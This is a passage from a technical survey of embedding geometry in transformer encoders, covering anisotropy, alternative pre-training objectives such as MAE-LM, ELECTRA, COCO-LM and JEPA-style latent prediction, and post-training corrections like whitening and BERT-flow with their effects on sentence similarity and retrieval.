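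Machina and Mercer reached the opposite conclusion in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (2024). Their counterexamples are the larger Pythia models, decoders that predict the next word. These models have isotropic vectors even though they use self-attention and their training vocabulary has many rare words. Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy to adjustments in the large models' final layer normalization.

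The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Godey and colleagues measured all layers and found that anisotropy is common among transformers, while the Pythia models show that the output need not be anisotropic. A final normalization's gains and biases can shrink a large coordinate and subtract a shared offset, regardless of what the earlier attention layers did. MiT and ViT are already evidence against calling anisotropy "inherent".

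Anisotropy also varies widely among recent decoders. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six large language models and found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. The figure appears to describe static embedding tables, so it is not directly comparable with the cosines of hidden states.

### Multilingual encoders

Multilingual BERT, which Google trained on 104 languages, has embeddings that form a cone, but no single coordinate dominates it. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, measured the model's last layer on Wikipedia text in English, Spanish, Arabic, Turkish, Sundanese and Swahili. The average cosine was between 0.24 and 0.27 in each language, compared with 0.34 for English BERT. The strongest coordinate contributed about 4% of the average cosine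 or less, compared with 39% in English BERT. On the exponential measure, multilingual BERT was roughly as anisotropic as English BERT.

XLM-R, a relative of RoBERTa that covers 100 languages, had average cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.96, and one coordinate contributed 88 to 90% of the average. RoBERTa's average in the same test was 0.77, with 70% from one coordinate and 25% from another.

A cone can therefore form without dominant coordinates, and training on many languages does not regularly produce them. One proposed explanation for dominant coordinates is the position vectors that BERT adds to its input. Rajaee and Pilehvar reject this explanation because multilingual BERT also uses position vectors but has no dominant coordinates. Their result shows at least that position vectors are not sufficient to produce them.

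Words of similar frequency lie close together in the multilingual space. Rare words are near the origin and frequent words are farther out, the reverse of English BERT.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's accuracy while leaving its vectors strongly anisotropic, which suggests that the cone may not be a serious defect. In *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to rate the similarity of sentence pairs. BERT's correlation with human ratings rose from 54 to 84 and RoBERTa's from 34 to 81. Their isotropy scores also rose, from 0.00001 to 0.004 for BERT and from 0.000003 to 0.0003 for RoBERTa, but remained far below 1. The vectors of the classification symbol were even more anisotropic in most layers.

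Fine-tuning changed the clusters more. In the pre-trained models, words of similar frequency formed separate regions, which faded during fine-tuning. Centering each cluster separately raised pre-trained BERT's correlation from 54 to 68 but lowered the fine-tuned model's from 84 to 80.

Removing the longest directions also has opposite effects on pre-trained and fine-tuned models. It improves pre-trained vectors on sentence similarity, but when Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the top 12 directions from fine-tuned models, BERT lost 2.3 points and RoBERTa lost 1.4. When they instead removed the 700 shortest of the 768 directions, BERT lost 1.5 points and RoBERTa lost 2.5. They conclude that fine-tuning concentrates task information in a few long directions, although RoBERTa's result supports this less clearly than BERT's.

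Meng and colleagues worried that fine-tuning would not use the dimensions that pre-training had set aside for mask symbols. Those unused dimensions would matter little on this task, since 68 directions were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

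## Pre-training experiments that change the masked objective

Comparing released models cannot show whether masked-word training causes a defect in the geometry of their vectors, or whether that defect lowers accuracy, because the models also differ in training data, vocabulary and training time. A better test is to train two encoders that differ only in the training objective, then compare their vectors and scores. Several groups have done this, usually to promote a new objective, so they may have tuned the new model more than its baseline.

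### Leaving mask symbols out of the encoder

Meng and colleagues proposed MAE-LM as a cure for the rank deficiency that their theorem describes. Suppose pre-training hides "bank" in "the bank was muddy". RoBERTa's encoder then processes four vectors, one of them for the mask symbol. MAE-LM's encoder processes only three, for "the", "was" and "muddy". Each keeps the position vector of its original place, so the gap stays visible. A second, shallower network then receives all four positions. Its input at position $i$ is

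$$\hat h_i^0=\begin{cases} e_{\mathrm{MASK}}+p_i & \text{if the word at } i \text{ is hidden}\\ h_i^L+p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $p_i$ is the position vector and $h_i^L$ the encoder's last-layer vector. Meng and colleagues call this network a decoder, although its attention runs in both directions, unlike GPT's. It predicts the hidden words with the usual masked-word loss. After pre-training they discard it and fine-tune the encoder alone.

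The design comes from image models, and earlier users valued it mainly for speed. Hiding 15% of the tokens shortens the encoder's input by 15%, which saves roughly as much computation as the decoder's four layers add.

Meng and colleagues trained MAE-LM and a RoBERTa of the same size on the same 16 GB of Wikipedia and books. They fine-tuned both on the eight GLUE tasks and on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, and took the median of five runs. The table lists the GLUE tasks by number of training examples.

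| Task | Training examples | RoBERTa | MAE-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment between sentences (RTE) | 2,500 | 75.5 | 79.1 |
| Paraphrases in news text (MRPC) | 3,700 | 88.7 | 90.2 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 5,800 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 8,500 | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 108,000 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
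| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 364,000 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Inference across text types (MNLI) | 393,000 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| GLUE average | | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0, exact match | | 78.3 | 81.1 |

MAE-LM gained an average of 1.3 points on the four small tasks and 0.5 on the four large ones. This fits Meng and colleagues' worry that a small dataset cannot train dimensions that pre-training left unused. But scores on small tasks vary more by chance, MAE-LM scored lower on CoLA, and RTE alone accounts for about half of the average gain on the small tasks. MAE-LM reached RoBERTa's final MNLI score in about 40% of RoBERTa's pre-training time.

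The RoBERTa baseline varies between papers by more than the GLUE gain. In *COCO-LM*, which has the same first author as the MAE-LM paper, Meng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) also trained a RoBERTa on 16 GB of Wikipedia and books for the same number of steps. It averaged 83.3 on GLUE, 1.9 points below the RoBERTa in the MAE-LM comparison, and scored only 68.2 on RTE. Such variation can come from the pre-training run or the fine-tuning recipe, and five fine-tuning runs per model do not capture it. The 2.8-point gain on SQuAD is harder to attribute to chance.

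MAE-LM also scored higher than RoBERTa's published results at larger scales, but it was not compared with a matched model there. Trained on 160 GB of text, it averaged 87.8 on GLUE, compared with 86.4 for RoBERTa. A 24-layer version trained on half as many sequences as RoBERTa scored 89.3, compared with 88.9.

### What produces MAE-LM's gain

Meng and colleagues changed one component of MAE-LM at a time to see which ones matter.

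| Variant | GLUE average |
|---|---|
| MAE-LM, four-layer decoder | 86.1 |
| Mask symbols in the encoder, no decoder (standard training) | 85.2 |
| Mask symbols in the encoder, with decoder | 85.1 |
| Mask symbols in the encoder, but the decoder starts from a fresh mask embedding | 85.9 |
| Random words in place of mask symbols | 85.1 |
| MAE-LM, two-layer decoder | 85.8 |
| MAE-LM, six-layer decoder | 84.8 |

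Adding a decoder does not help by itself. In the fourth row's variant, the encoder still processes mask symbols, but the decoder replaces the encoder's outputs for them with the plain mask embedding. This recovers 0.7 of the 0.9 points. Meng and colleagues conclude that training the mask vectors to gain rank inside the encoder causes the harm, and that removing this pressure largely repairs it.

The gain may come from training the last-layer vectors of the real tokens, rather than from freeing dimensions. In standard training, no prediction error flows back through the last-layer vector of an unselected token. In MAE-LM and the variant with fresh mask embeddings, the decoder has to predict the hidden words from those vectors, so the loss trains them directly. The variant with an ordinary decoder cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the encoder's mask vectors already hold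 the prediction and the decoder can ignore the real tokens.

Replacing mask symbols with random words should also prevent the deficiency, since the encoder then receives only real tokens, but it did not improve the score. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the wrong words spoiling the context, which is plausible but means that the variant cannot confirm the theory. The model with a six-layer decoder scored below RoBERTa even though its encoder never processed a mask symbol. Meng and colleagues suggest that a strong decoder can solve the task without good vectors from the encoder. Changing the decoder depth moved the score by 1.3 points, more than the gap between MAE-LM and RoBERTa.

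In a further experiment they gave the encoder a fraction of the mask symbols and sent the rest only to the decoder. Scores on GLUE and SQuAD fell steadily as the fraction rose. This trend is better evidence than a comparison of any two models, because chance differences between runs would be unlikely to produce it.

The effective rank measurements also matched the theory's prediction. On text without mask symbols, MAE-LM's encoder closed the rank gap seen in RoBERTa. Its advantage persisted after fine-tuning on MNLI, so fine-tuning did not restore RoBERTa's missing rank. However, the rank comparison covers only these two models. Measuring rank for the variants in the table would show whether models with higher rank are also more accurate.

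Meng and colleagues propose that fine-tuning an encoder on a task rewritten as a fill-in-the-blank question partly avoids the deficiency, because the input again contains a mask symbol. If so, MAE-LM's lead over RoBERTa should be smaller with this method than with an ordinary classifier. In their results with 16 training examples per class, the lead was 1.7 points with fill-in-the-blank questions and 1.4 points with an ordinary classifier. This does not support the prediction, but the test is weak because scores on single tasks often varied by several points between training samples.

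### A loss on what context adds

Fu and colleagues kept masked-word training and added a second loss, which they call TACO. It rests on a simple estimate of what the context contributes to a token's vector:

$$g_i = h_i - e_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the last-layer vector and $e_i$ the token's static embedding. For each token $x$, the loss compares $g_x$ with the difference vector $g_c$ of a token within five positions of it, and with the vectors $g_1,\dots,g_{50}$ of random tokens from other texts:

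$$L = -\log\frac{\exp(\cos(g_x,g_c)/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(g_x,g_c)/\tau)+\sum_{k=1}^{50}\exp(\cos(g_x,g_k)/\tau)},\qquad \tau=0.07$$

Contrastive losses like this one pull matching pairs together and push other pairs apart. If the neighbor's cosine is 0.5 and all the random tokens have a cosine of 0, the loss is 0.04. If the random tokens have a cosine of 0.4, the loss rises to 2.56. The loss therefore rewards similarity within a text and penalizes vectors for crowding into a cone. It applies at every position, so it directly trains the last-layer vectors of real tokens.

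On the small model, TACO raised the average GLUE validation score after 250,000 steps from 75.0 to 76.2. It reached 74.9 after 50,000 steps, which is the fivefold speedup in training steps that Fu and colleagues report. On the test sets, the gain was only 0.5 points, with better results on six of eight tasks. The base-size model improved from 80.9 to 81.8 and needed about half as many steps to match ordinary training.

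TACO did worse when Fu and colleagues applied the new loss only to the 15% of positions chosen for prediction, so the number of trained positions matters. With fewer than ten random tokens for comparison, it did little better than ordinary training. It also did worse when the loss drew the neighbor from a window of more than 50 positions.

Subtracting the static embedding looks like a test of the claim that contextual vectors are a linear map of static ones, but it is not. If the strong claim held exactly, with $h_i = e_iA + b$, the difference would be

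$$g_i = e_i(A-I)+b$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is still a function of the word alone, and it vanishes only in the special case where $A$ is the identity and $b$ is zero. Suppose instead that $h = 2e + c$, with $e=(1,0)$ from the word and $c=(0,1)$ from the context. Then $h=(2,1)$ and $g=(1,1)$, so half of the squared length of $g$ still comes from the word. BERT's layer normalizations rescale the copy of the embedding at every layer, so there is little reason to expect that subtracting it once, at its original size, removes the right amount.

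A falling loss also does not prove that the vectors contain context. Even an encoder that only applied a linear map could lower the loss by moving the static embeddings of words that appear in the same texts, such as "bank" and "muddy", closer together, much as word2vec does. A direct test would fit $A$ and $b$ by regression and measure how much of $h_i$ remains. Fu and colleagues describe their subtraction as the simplest option and do not present it as a test. Their ablations vary which positions the losses cover but omit the obvious control of applying the same contrastive loss to $h_i$ itself.

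With TACO, tokens within a text stayed highly similar to the end of training, which Chen and colleagues would count as a defect, yet accuracy rose. This shows that high token uniformity is compatible with better scores, but not that it is useful, since the loss also pushed different texts apart.

### Training every token

Masked-word training predicts only 15% of the tokens, so the model learns less from each sentence, according to Google Research's *More Efficient NLP Model Pre-training with ELECTRA*. *ELECTRA* (Clark and Manning, 2020) trains its main encoder on replaced token detection instead of word prediction. A small generator, trained by ordinary masked-word prediction, fills each masked position with a likely word, such as "road" for "bank" in "the bank was muddy". The main encoder then labels every token in the sentence as original or replaced. After pre-training, developers keep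 the main encoder and discard the generator.

ELECTRA's main encoder never receives a mask symbol, and the loss covers every real token. The model gives the token at position $i$ the label "original" with probability $\sigma(w\cdot h_i)$, where $w$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues attribute ELECTRA's success partly to the absence of mask symbols. ELECTRA is not a clean test of their theory, because it also changes the task and the number of trained positions.

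Meng, Xiong and colleagues then built COCO-LM on ELECTRA's scheme, replacing its yes-or-no task with two others. In the first, the encoder is trained to detect replaced tokens and restore the original words. In the second, a contrastive loss compares two versions of the same text, one with replaced words and one cropped to 90% of its length. The loss pulls their classification-symbol vectors together and pushes the vectors of other texts away. The team trained RoBERTa, ELECTRA and COCO-LM in the same setting.

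| Model | GLUE average | SQuAD 2.0, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 83.3 | 77.7 |
| ELECTRA | 85.5 | 79.7 |
| COCO-LM | 87.2 | 82.4 |

ELECTRA beat RoBERTa by 2.2 points on GLUE, although its vectors form a narrower cone. Meng, Xiong and colleagues measured the cosine between the classification-symbol vectors of sentence pairs before fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, most random pairs had a cosine near 0.8, higher than many pairs that people had rated as equivalent in meaning. In ELECTRA, nearly all pairs, random or equivalent, had a cosine of around 0.9. The training task may explain this. In COCO-LM's version of the scheme, only 7 to 8% of the tokens end up replaced, so more than 90% of the correct labels are "original". Almost every vector therefore needs a large component along $w$, and a shared offset of this kind produces a cone.

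One weakness of the measurement is that RoBERTa's pre-training has no task for the classification symbol, so the symbol's vector is a poor summary of a sentence. Averages over all tokens might look different. Still, ELECTRA fine-tunes better than its masked-word counterpart even though cosine similarity between its sentence vectors is almost unusable.

*COCO-LM* also reports a more direct experiment, which repaired the cone during pre-training. With the contrastive loss, the cosines of random pairs centered on 0 and many equivalent pairs came close to 1. But the loss raised the average GLUE score by only 0.1 points when added to replaced token detection alone (86.8 to 86.9), and by 0.3 points when the model was also trained to restore words (86.9 to 87.2). It helped somewhat more when labels were scarce. With 1% of MNLI's training examples, it raised accuracy by 0.8 points on one test set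 and 0.5 on the other.

Another ablation in *COCO-LM* bears on the claim that encoders collapse to a function of the input word. When the team trained the encoder only to output the original word at every position of the corrupted text, the GLUE average dropped to 84.7. The input word is the right answer at more than 90% of positions, so this objective rewards copying far more than masked-word training does. Of these objectives, it is the most likely to drive vectors towards a function of their own static embeddings, but *COCO-LM* reports accuracy for this ablation, not how linear the vectors became. Fu and colleagues also got disappointing results when they trained a model to predict visible tokens.

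High GLUE scores do not carry over to sentence similarity, and *Are ELECTRA's Sentence Embeddings Beyond Repair?* (2024) studies this gap layer by layer. It finds that ELECTRA's generator, the small masked-word model that developers normally discard, produces sentence vectors that perform on par with BERT's, even though they are much shorter and the model has far fewer parameters. Masked-word training may leave better sentence vectors than the ELECTRA objective that replaced it, despite a lower GLUE score.

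### Predicting vectors instead of words

A masked-word model has to recover the exact hidden word. Critics of this objective, including Yann LeCun, argue that reconstructing every detail wastes capacity. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), works well for images. It trains the network to predict a vector that represents the hidden part of the input. One encoder processes the visible part, and a target encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, processes the whole input. A predictor then estimates the target encoder's vectors at the hidden positions.

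Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, combined the two objectives for text. The loss is

$$L=\lambda L_{\mathrm{JEPA}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{JEPA}}$ is 1 minus the average cosine between predicted and target vectors, $L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is the masked-word loss and the model learns the weight $\lambda$ during training. Boukhari trained this hybrid and a masked-word baseline on English Wikipedia for three passes through the data, then froze both encoders and trained only small classifiers on top of them.

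The hybrid's vectors spread more evenly than the baseline's. Boukhari measured this with uniformity, the logarithm of the average of $e^{-2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}$ over pairs of vectors rescaled to length 1. Uniformity is 0 if all vectors coincide and about −4 if they spread evenly over many dimensions. On SST-2, with averaged token vectors, the hybrid scored −0.160 and the baseline −0.052. Both scores are close to total collapse. If all pairs had the same cosine, it would be 0.96 for the hybrid and 0.99 for the baseline.

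The hybrid's vectors also contained less information about the exact wording. A classifier that tests for this information reached an accuracy of 0.663 on SST-2 with the hybrid and 0.754 with the baseline, and the hybrid scored lower on all five datasets. A similar test for meaning gave nearly equal results, 0.643 and 0.635. This is what one would expect if masked-word training ties vectors to word identity and latent prediction weakens that tie. The entropy-based effective rank, computed from vectors that keep the largest value of each coordinate across a text's tokens, was higher for the hybrid on four of the five datasets.

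These changes did not consistently improve accuracy. The hybrid scored 67.6% on SST-2 against 68.7%, and 50.8% on MNLI against 51.4%. The correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.28 for both. The hybrid did better only on paraphrase detection, where it scored 63.1 against 59.8. Boukhari expects larger gains from longer training. But these models are weak, as a fully trained and fine-tuned BERT reaches about 93% on SST-2, and it is hard to know whether differences this early in training would persist.

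*The JEPA Paradox in Language*, published a month after Boukhari's paper, argues that pure latent prediction is unsuited to text. Its argument starts from the squared-error loss. For a given context, the single prediction $\hat z$ with the smallest expected error is the average of the possible targets $z$, and the loss splits into two parts:

$$E\lVert \hat z-z\rVert^2 = E\lVert \hat z-\bar z\rVert^2 + E\lVert z-\bar z\rVert^2$$

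where $\bar z$ is the average target given the context. Training the predictor can reduce the first part but not the second. Suppose "the MASK was muddy" leaves "bank" and "road" equally likely, and that the target encoder gives them the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The best prediction is (0, 0), which represents neither word, and its expected squared error is 1. A masked-word model can simply give each word a probability of 0.5.

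The error can fall further only if the target encoder gives "bank" and "road" the same vector. The error is then 0, but the vectors no longer distinguish the two words. The paper proves that an encoder can reach zero loss by sorting texts into a few classes and assigning one vector to each class, if the targets depend only on the same classes. Masked-word training does not allow this shortcut, because its targets are words from a fixed vocabulary, not vectors the network produces. The problem is less severe for images, because the surroundings of a hidden patch usually narrow down what it can contain.

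To test the argument, the researchers trained T-JEPA, an encoder the size of BERT-large, on 100,000 web sentences with latent prediction as the only objective, and compared it with an image model of the same kind. They tracked how well the visible context identified the hidden target. This measure levelled off early for text but kept rising for images. The text model's validation loss spiked at step 9,340. Its effective rank on held-out sentences later fell to 1.57, and the average cosine similarity between sentences approached 1. The researchers conclude that the unpredictability of the targets preceded and caused the collapse.

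The order of events is less clear than this account suggests. Out of 1,280 dimensions, the text model's effective rank was only about 4.7 before the spike, and the stable image model's settled at 4.7 to 4.85. In five repeated runs on different text samples, the average cosine stayed near 1 for almost all of training, so the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction from early on. The runs do confirm that the text model eventually collapses.

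The researchers trained several base-size encoders on 3 million sentences, froze them and tested them as sources of features. BERT, trained on masked words, classified 81.9% of film reviews correctly, while T-JEPA classified 50.0% correctly, which is chance. T-JEPA also retrieved nothing relevant on two search tests. BYOL, which trains two encoders to agree on two versions of a sentence, reached 50.2% on the film reviews when both versions had masked spans, and 61.8% when one version was intact and the other had some words replaced by plausible alternatives. This supports the argument about ambiguity, because masking leaves more possible completions open than replacement does.

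Boukhari's results are compatible with the collapse of T-JEPA because the hybrid kept the masked-word loss. The same pattern appears in decoders. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues on translating descriptions into regular expressions, which are formulas for matching text. A model trained only on word prediction reached 57.3% accuracy, one trained on both word and latent prediction reached 70.4%, and one trained only on latent prediction reached 0%. The experiments leave out data2vec, an earlier system that predicts a teacher network's vectors from masked text, so they do not show that every latent objective fails on its own.

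One proposed safeguard against collapse, SIGReg, pushes the vectors as a whole towards an even spread in all directions. The paper's reply uses the split of the total covariance into two parts:

$$\Sigma = E[\mathrm{Cov}(z\mid x)] + \mathrm{Cov}(E[z\mid x])$$

The first part is the variation that remains once the context $x$ is known, and the second is the variation that the context explains. SIGReg constrains only the sum of the two parts, so random noise vectors would satisfy it perfectly even though their second part is zero. The researchers predict that T-JEPA with SIGReg would pass every test of rank and isotropy and still do much worse than BERT, but they have not run the experiment.

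### What recent encoders changed

Recent general-purpose encoders adopted few of these objectives. ModernBERT, introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), and *NeoBERT* (2025) still learn by predicting masked words. Their designers instead changed the architecture, the amount of training text and the input length. The table follows the comparison in *NeoBERT*.

| | BERT base | RoBERTa base | ModernBERT base | NeoBERT |
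|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 12 | 22 | 28 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 768 | 768 | 768 |
| Parameters | 120 million | 125 million | 149 million | 250 million |
| Position information | Added vectors | Added vectors | Rotation inside attention | Rotation inside attention |
| Normalization | After each addition | After each addition | Before each block | Before each block |
| Training text | 13 GB | 160 GB | Undisclosed | 2.8 TB |

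ModernBERT also accepts inputs of 8,192 tokens, sixteen times BERT's limit, and alternates between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text.

Some of these changes should affect the defects in different directions. Normalizing before each block should preserve rank better, if Everett's results extend to trained networks. Rotating queries and keys gives mask symbols the lowest possible starting rank, and adding layers gives the tokens of a sentence more opportunity to become alike. NeoBERT combines all three changes, with more than twice as many layers as BERT base at the same width, so findings about BERT's geometry may not apply to it.

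Encoders trained to predict masked words can still outperform those trained with newer objectives. DeBERTaV3, a 2021 encoder that uses ELECTRA-style pre-training, led base-size encoders on GLUE until ModernBERT overtook it three years later with masked-word training. The two models also differ in architecture and data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

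## Correcting the vectors after training

Changing the objective means pre-training a new model. Keeping the trained network and correcting the vectors it produces takes less computation. Researchers developed most of these corrections for rating how similar two sentences are, a task on which BERT's vectors did surprisingly badly.

### Worse than averaged word vectors

Benchmarks for semantic textual similarity (STS) consist of sentence pairs that people have rated from 0 to 5. BERT predicts these ratings well if it is fine-tuned on them and reads both sentences together, but this is slow. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) reports that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way would take about 50 million runs of the network, or 65 hours, compared with about 5 seconds using one vector per sentence.

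They tested whether BERT's vectors could be used this way without further training. The scores are rank correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100, as in the SoftDecay tests.

| Sentence vector | STS benchmark | SICK-R | Average of seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GloVe word vectors | 58.0 | 53.8 | 61.3 |
| Average of BERT's last-layer vectors | 46.4 | 58.4 | 54.8 |
| BERT's classification symbol | 16.5 | 42.6 | 29.2 |

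BERT therefore scored lower on average than static vectors, which use no context. The result depends on the setup, however. *SBERT-WK* (2020) reports an average of 60.6 for BERT and 58.7 for GloVe. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) averages two of BERT's layers instead of using only the last, and its scores on the same seven collections average 63.7.

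### Why masked-word training should produce similar vectors

Li and colleagues argue that BERT should have done well. Let $h_c$ be the vector for a context $c$ and $w_x$ the embedding of a word $x$. In a well-trained model,

$$h_c\cdot w_x \approx \log p(x\mid c)+\lambda_c = \mathrm{PMI}(x,c)+\log p(x)+\lambda_c$$

where $\lambda_c$ depends only on the context. PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is in this context than overall. If "bank" fills 1% of all blanks but 50% of the blanks in "the MASK was muddy", the PMI is ln 50, or about 3.9.

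If two contexts both predict "bank", training moves their vectors towards the embedding of "bank", and so towards each other, even though the loss never compares the two contexts directly. Across the whole vocabulary, contexts with similar meanings should end up with similar vectors.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to the cone and to the term $\log p(x)$, which depends only on word frequency. In BERT's embedding table, the vectors of the 100 most frequent words have an average length of 0.95, compared with 1.45 for the rarest group they measured. The average distance to the three nearest neighbors is 0.77 for the frequent words and 1.30 for the rare ones. Li and colleagues infer that the space around rare words has "holes" where meaning is poorly defined, and that averaged sentence vectors may fall into them.

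The neighbor distances are weaker evidence than they look, because longer vectors are farther apart even when the angle between them is the same. If neighboring vectors have equal lengths, these distances correspond to cosines of about 0.67 for frequent words and 0.60 for rare ones. The derivation also concerns context vectors at predicted positions, whereas sentence vectors are averages over real tokens, whose last-layer vectors the loss barely trains.

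### Four corrections

Each correction uses a collection of unrated vectors to estimate one transformation, then applies it to every vector.

The oldest of the four removes the mean and the strongest directions. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, developed it for static word vectors, which also share a large offset. Their word2vec vectors had an average length of 2.04 and a mean vector of length 0.69. The method subtracts the mean $\mu$, finds the $D$ directions $u_1,\dots,u_D$ along which the centered vectors vary most, and removes each vector's component along them:

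$$v' = (v-\mu)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i\cdot(v-\mu)\big)u_i$$

Mu and Viswanath suggest setting $D$, the number of directions removed, to about 1% of the dimensions, which would be 7 or 8 for BERT. They remove the strongest directions, rather than the weakest as dimension reduction normally does, because a word's coordinates along the top two largely reflect its frequency. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same steps to contextual vectors.

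Standardization, which Timkey and van Schijndel used against dominant coordinates, centers and rescales each coordinate separately. Whitening goes further and also removes the correlations between coordinates. Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, factor the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into a rotation $U$ and a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ of variances, and compute

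$$\tilde x=(x-\mu)W,\qquad W=U\Lambda^{-1/2},\qquad \Sigma=U\Lambda U^\top$$

Keeping only the first $k$ columns of $W$ also shortens the vectors.

The fourth correction, BERT-flow, is nonlinear. Li and colleagues train a small network $f$ that maps each sentence vector $u$ to a point $z=f(u)$, so that the points follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which is isotropic. BERT's own weights stay fixed. Training maximizes

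$$\log p_Z(f(u))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(u)}{\partial u}\right|$$

where $p_Z$ is the Gaussian density. Without the second term, the network could send every vector to the origin, where the density is highest. The network must also be invertible, so that it loses no information. Its main building block splits a vector into two halves, keeps the first and adds a learned function $g$ of the first to the second. If the halves are 1 and 2 and $g(1)=5$, the result is (1, 7), and subtracting $g(1)$ undoes the step.

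A small example shows how the linear corrections differ. Suppose four sentences have the vectors A = (14, 12), B = (12, 14), C = (8, 6) and D = (6, 8). Their mean is (10, 10), and subtracting it leaves (4, 2), (2, 4), (−2, −4) and (−4, −2). The covariance matrix and the whitening matrix are

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}10&8\\8&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad W=\begin{pmatrix}1/6&1/2\\1/6&-1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance is 18 along (1, 1) and 2 along (1, −1). Whitening turns the four vectors into (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The table gives the cosine between A and each of the other three.

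| Treatment | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| Subtracting the mean | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Standardization | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Whitening | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Subtracting the mean and removing the top direction | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Before any correction, A is closest to C because the two differ only along the direction of the shared offset, and differences in that direction barely change the cosine. Subtracting the mean makes B the closest to A. Standardization has no further effect because both coordinates already have the same variance. Removing the top direction makes A and C identical, while whitening leaves B and C equally close to A. The best choice depends on whether the top direction encodes meaning or something irrelevant, such as word frequency, which cannot be determined from the vectors alone.

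### Gains on sentence similarity

Li and colleagues tested their method on the same seven datasets as Su and colleagues. All the corrected vectors in the table start from the average of two layers. Li and colleagues describe these as the last two layers, but according to Su and colleagues, Li's code averages the first and the last.

| BERT-base vectors | STS benchmark | SICK-R | Average of seven |
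|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 47.3 | 58.2 | 56.2 |
| First and last layers | 59.0 | 63.8 | 63.7 |
| Flow, fitted on other sentences | 58.6 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Flow, fitted on the test collections | 70.7 | 63.1 | 69.6 |
| Whitening, fitted on other sentences | 68.2 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| Whitening, fitted on the test collections | 71.3 | 60.6 | 69.2 |
| The same, keeping 256 of 768 dimensions | 71.4 | 62.2 | 69.9 |

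Whitening did about as well as the flow and required no neural network training, and discarding two thirds of the dimensions did not reduce performance. The largest gain, 7.5 points, came from adding the first layer. In *WhiteningBERT*, Huang, Tang and colleagues also found, across four pre-trained models, that combining top and bottom layers beat using top layers alone and that whitening consistently helped.

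The best scores depend on fitting the correction to the sentences in the test collections, without using their ratings. A search engine could do the same with its own documents, but would have to refit the correction for each new collection. On SICK-R, whitening lowered the score.

Li and colleagues also compared their flow with simpler corrections on the STS benchmark, where the uncorrected vectors scored 47.3. Standardization alone raised the score to 55.5. Removing only the strongest direction gave 51.8, and removing only the ten strongest gave 60.4. The flow reached 65.6, and two linear steps, standardization and the removal of six directions, together achieved most of that gain with a score of 63.5.

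Corrections helped less when the vectors were already good. Li and colleagues found that a flow fitted to the test collections raised scores by about 2.9 points on average when BERT had been fine-tuned on labeled inference pairs, compared with 5.9 points without fine-tuning. The gain from whitening fell from 5.5 points without fine-tuning to about 1.5 with it.

Li and colleagues also tested how much BERT's sentence vectors reflect exact wording. They correlated the similarity of each sentence pair with the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. The correlation was −0.25 for human ratings, −0.50 for BERT's cosines and −0.28 for the cosines after the flow. BERT therefore tends to overrate the similarity of pairs such as "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant". This pattern would appear if the vectors were close to a fixed function of the words, but also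 if they contained context and a strong copy of each word.

### Tests on search

*Generative or Contrastive?* (2022) warns that good scores on sentence similarity do not necessarily mean good search results. In *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2022) tested the corrections directly on search, using two BERT-based systems that they fine-tuned to rank documents. RepBERT adds up the token vectors of each text and compares the query's vector with the document's. ColBERT keeps the token vectors separate and adds up the similarities between query tokens and document tokens.

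They then froze each system and fitted whitening or a flow on its training collection. Glow is the type of flow that Li and colleagues adapted. The test collections were MS-MARCO (web search), Robust04 (mostly news) and ClueWeb09b (web pages). The measure is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. The RepBERT scores below are for corrections to whole-text vectors.

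| System | Trained on | Tested on | Uncorrected | Whitening | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERT | MS-MARCO | MS-MARCO | 0.590 | 0.630 | 0.638 |
| ColBERT | Robust04 | Robust04 | 0.402 | 0.423 | 0.412 |
| ColBERT | ClueWeb09b | ClueWeb09b | 0.288 | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| ColBERT | MS-MARCO | Robust04 | 0.343 | 0.412 | 0.429 |
| RepBERT | MS-MARCO | MS-MARCO | 0.330 | 0.406 | 0.398 |
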